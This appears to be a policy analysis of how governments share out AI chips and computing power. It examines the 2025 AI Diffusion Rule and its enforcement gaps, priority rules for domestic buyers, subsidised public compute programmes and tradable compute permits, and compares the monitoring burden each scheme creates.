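The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the most detailed scheme any government has written for sharing out chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security put 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, in a first tier whose companies could buy advanced chips without a licence if they made certain promises. China, Macau and 21 other countries stayed under strict controls. Every other country, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025), got an allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 of the newer B200s. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a country could double its allowance if its government gave the United States certain assurances.

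Chips below the export-control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, didn't count toward a country's allowance, so a country could add any number of these slower chips. BIS also declined to set allowances beyond 2027 because it couldn't predict what security or the industry would require. Even with perfect compliance, officials would have had to set new allowances every few years.

BIS planned to track limits for companies as well as countries. A public dashboard in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* listed each country's allowance and how much of it BIS had licensed. Companies that passed a security review could become "validated end users", whose chips didn't count against the country's total. Some would have had their own allowance in each country. Others, mainly large cloud companies from the first tier, faced limits on where they could put their chips.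 According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), American companies with this status had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter outside the first tier and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

Percentage limits like these are close to what Nozick meant by a pattern, because a company can breach them without exporting anything. Suppose a cloud company has a million H100-equivalents, 70,000 of them in Brazil. If it retires 100,000 old chips in Texas, Brazil's share rises from 7% to 7.8%. To check the limit, BIS would have needed up-to-date figures for everything the company owned, including chips that never leave the United States.

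A separate exemption for small orders, BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), let a buyer outside the restricted countries receive up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit covered a parent company's purchases from all sellers combined, but no seller could see what the others had shipped. Each seller therefore had to get a signed statement from the buyer and send it to BIS within 30 days of the export. A dishonest buyer could have ordered 1,700 chips from each of ten sellers in the same month and received all 17,000 before the first statement was due. Exporters also had to enter a special code in their customs filings (*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*), which gave BIS a second check.

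The exemption also loosened the country limits. The dashboard counted licensed chips, so exempt ones apparently didn't appear on it. Thirty unrelated companies, each buying the maximum the exemption allowed, could have imported as much in one year as their country's allowance for all three years.

Buyers in the first tier had to promise not to resell chips to restricted users, and not to rent out enough computing power for a company from outside the tier to train the most advanced kind of model. BIS thus tried to limit rentals nearly two years before its November 2026 rule. Collecting the promises would have cost little, but checking them would have required the same long-term tracking of data centres' customers.

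### Objections, withdrawal and what remains

Critics objected more to the scheme's reach than to any single form. ITIF, a pro-innovation think tank in Washington, argued in *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) that country caps would harm American competitiveness, security and foreign policy. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the rule "sweeping" and "interventionist" because it dictated where chips could go, how owners had to secure them and how owners could share AI capabilities.

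Some of the burden came from the way companies can split control of a data centre. One may own the building, another the chips, and a third may control who can log in. BIS wanted the owner of the chips to apply for validated status, name the other companies involved and, if necessary, get written assurances from them. Validated companies would also have had to meet FedRAMP High, a security standard designed for the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. BIS received 67 comments on the rule (BIS, 2025).

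Companies didn't have to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule until 15 May 2025. A week before that date, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration wanted a simpler replacement. BIS then told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised to rescind it formally, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A year later, BIS still had a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

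The Commerce Department had called Biden's rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but by March 2026 it was considering a replacement in which orders of up to 1,000 top Nvidia chips would get simplified treatment and larger ones would need approval in advance. Buyers of 200,000 or more would have to invest in American data centres and might have to admit inspectors. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* described the scheme as more restrictive and more complex than Biden's rule.

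The Diffusion Rule lists the information that officials thought they needed to enforce a chip quota, after two years of enforcing chip controls. The list includes parent companies, locations, resale, large rentals and each big company's worldwide holdings. A future quota could drop some of these, but each omission would leave an obvious way around it. Because the rule never operated, it doesn't show what a quota costs to enforce or how many buyers would cheat.

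The country limits might have been fairly cheap to monitor. About 150 countries were in the second tier, and most would never have spent the $1.6 billion needed to reach the limit of 50,000 H100s. Supervisors could have concentrated on the few countries near the limit and monitored the rest mainly for purchases by smugglers.

### Putting domestic buyers first

A priority rule changes who gets chips first without changing the total supply. The GAIN AI Act, from Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them abroad. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the bill. The administration feared the bill would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips.

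The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators later removed it, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). MeriTalk confirmed that it was missing from the final agreement. The January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China kept a weaker form of priority by tying those sales to supply for American customers. Kasanmascheff reported in late November 2026, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, that the Senate's main chip proposal in the next defence bill was a ban on exporting some of the most powerful chips to countries including China. A ban is easier to check than a priority rule because officials don't have to know what other customers ordered.

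Enforcing priority would mean auditing the order books of a few chip designers, which is far less work than tracking every holder. The difficulty is that officials would have to decide which orders reflect real demand. Suppose a company can make 100,000 chips, American buyers need 70,000 and foreign buyers want 50,000. The foreign buyers should get 30,000, but if American cloud companies order 100,000 to be safe, the foreign buyers get none. An American buyer could also resell chips abroad at a profit, in which case ordinary export controls would have to catch the sale.

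Enforcement should take less work when chips are plentiful, because a seller that can fill every order doesn't need to prioritize customers. The US government already has some power of this kind. Sastry and colleagues note that the Defense Production Act lets it order standard products and have its orders filled before those of other customers. Enforcing that priority requires checking only the government's own purchases.

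Their proposed "compute reserve" would involve much more intervention. They imagine officials reviewing the risks every six months and, if progress looked too fast, letting buyers have half of what they ordered while the reserve bought the rest. Holding back a million H100s would tie up about $31 billion. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.3 each year, the chips would lose around $3.8 billion in value in six months. The reserve could earn some of this back by renting the chips out for harmless work, though someone would have to check that the work was harmless.

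### Public computing time

Governments can also give researchers and small companies computing time without taking any from others. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. Technology companies contributed some of the computing time, and the first awards went to 35 projects. A federal task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

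The European Union provides compute through EuroHPC, which runs its shared supercomputers. By October 2025, EuroHPC had chosen 19 "AI factories", which offer computing time and technical help. The EU also plans several much larger sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore, or $1.25 billion, over five years. By late 2025, the mission offered more than 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. If all were as fast as an H100, they would amount to about 0.2% of the world's AI compute.

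All three programmes choose recipients from applications. American researchers and teachers submit proposals for review. EuroHPC gives newcomers small amounts of computing time quickly and has experts assess larger requests. In India, start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies apply for time on chips that mostly belong to private companies. The government pays up to 40% of the cost, so it has to check suppliers' bills as well as users.

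Officials may have to monitor what academic users do with the computing time, as well as check who gets it. Sastry and colleagues point out that badly supervised research grants have sometimes paid for dangerous or unethical work. There seem to be no public figures on how often recipients misuse or resell computing time, and because the programmes are so young, a lack of scandals is weak evidence that misuse or resale is rare.

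Resale should still be easier to detect than under a chip quota, because the chips never leave the data centre. A recipient who wanted to sell time would have to share a login or secretly run a customer's work, and the operator already records how much time each account uses. The operator could close an account within minutes of finding a violation. However, the incentive to resell grows with the subsidy. A start-up that pays 60% of the market price could gain 40% of that price by reselling, while a laboratory that gets its time free could gain all of it.

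Handing over the chips themselves would be harder to supervise and perhaps less useful. Sastry and colleagues doubt that simply reserving chips for poorer countries would do much good at present, since many lack the electricity, water and expertise to run large data centres. They prefer long-term technical and financial help, with subsidised access to existing data centres in the meantime.

### Permits that companies can trade

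Tradable permits let companies decide among themselves who gets compute, while the government controls the total. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose such a system to save energy and help smaller companies. It would cover inference (running finished models for customers) but not training, because they think a limit on training would be too harsh on research.

A public body would issue free permits each year, measured in units of power such as a megawatt. Each company would receive

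A = O × B × C

where O is how much computing it does, B is the power an efficient company needs for each operation, and C is an adjustment, normally 1. Suppose two companies do the same amount of work, and an efficient company would need 100 megawatts for it. Both get 100 megawatts of permits. One needs only 80, so it can sell 20 or save them for a later year. The other needs 125 and has to buy 25. Companies that use more power than their permits cover would face heavy penalties. From Bornstein and Bedi's 2025 figures for OpenAI, answering 2.5 billion questions a day took an average of about 35 megawatts.

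They also offer a proof that companies would use less compute. In their model, each extra operation benefits a company less than the one before. If an operation costs a, the best number of operations is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), where k describes how quickly the benefit falls. If the company must also give up a permit worth b for each operation, the best number becomes x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and permits worth as much as the computing costs (b = a), use falls by 29%.

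The proof shows that companies buy less of something when its price rises, and a tax of b would have the same effect. The proof covers a single year and treats the number of permits as fixed. Under the actual formula, a company that does more computing gets more permits, which gives it a reason not to cut back. The total number of permits is not firmly capped either. If computing tripled while the efficiency standard tightened by 30%, the number of permits would more than double.

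Bornstein and Bedi also assume in their model that everyone obeys, and they don't explain how officials would verify a company's use. A power meter would reliably measure a building's total electricity use, as instruments do for emissions from American smokestacks. But only inference needs permits, and the same chips can do training, so a company short of permits could describe its inference as training. Inspectors could disprove this only by seeing what the chips were doing.

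One answer is to measure use inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes digital licences that a chip reads before it will run. It reports Petrie's proposal to count the chip's clock cycles, which are easy to record, hard to tamper with and roughly proportional to the number of operations. A permit could then be a licence for a certain number of cycles, and a company that bought more permits would receive a new licence. Counting cycles alone wouldn't distinguish training from inference, but also measuring the data moving between chips might help. Research on such licences is at an early stage.

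Another design requires permits for building compute instead of using it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries agree to cap their production of compute and robots and confine AI-enabled industry to special zones. Governments would auction permits to build within the cap, companies could trade them freely, and every citizen would receive a share of the proceeds. Because companies pay before they build, the scheme should be harder to evade than a tax on existing chips, especially if officials monitor the zones closely.

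Under Plan A, officials would have to match each chip in a zone with a permit and search for chips outside the zones. They wouldn't have to correct the effects of trade, because the plan sets no target for any company's share. One company could buy most of the permits without breaking a rule. The plan spreads the money from compute widely but lets ownership stay concentrated, which makes it easier to police than equal shares.

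### Repeated intervention or repeated funding

| Scheme | What officials have to check | What makes the work recur |
|---|---|---|
| Quota for each country or company | Holdings, resale and rental | Transfers that change the shares, and new allowances each period |
| Priority for domestic buyers | Sellers' orders and whether they are genuine | Each sale while chips are scarce |
| Tradable permits | Chips or their use, matched against permits | New chips or yearly accounts, but not changes in who holds permits |
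| Subsidised computing time | Recipients and suppliers | New applicants and new budgets |

Hume's and Nozick's argument applies best to a quota, because ordinary sales and rentals keep upsetting a quota. Tradable permits also need permanent enforcement, but only of the total. A subsidy requires officials to check new recipients each year, but mostly it requires money to replace chips as they wear out. At the prices used earlier, the chips alone for a public data centre with 10,000 H100s would cost about $78 million a year.

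That holds only if the government offers a fixed amount of compute. If it wants universities to keep a fixed share of the world's compute, its purchases have to grow as fast as everyone else's. The capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so even with cheaper chips, spending would have to rise about 1.9-fold a year. After four years, the annual bill would be nearly 14 times as high, even though the scheme requires no inspections of private companies' chips.
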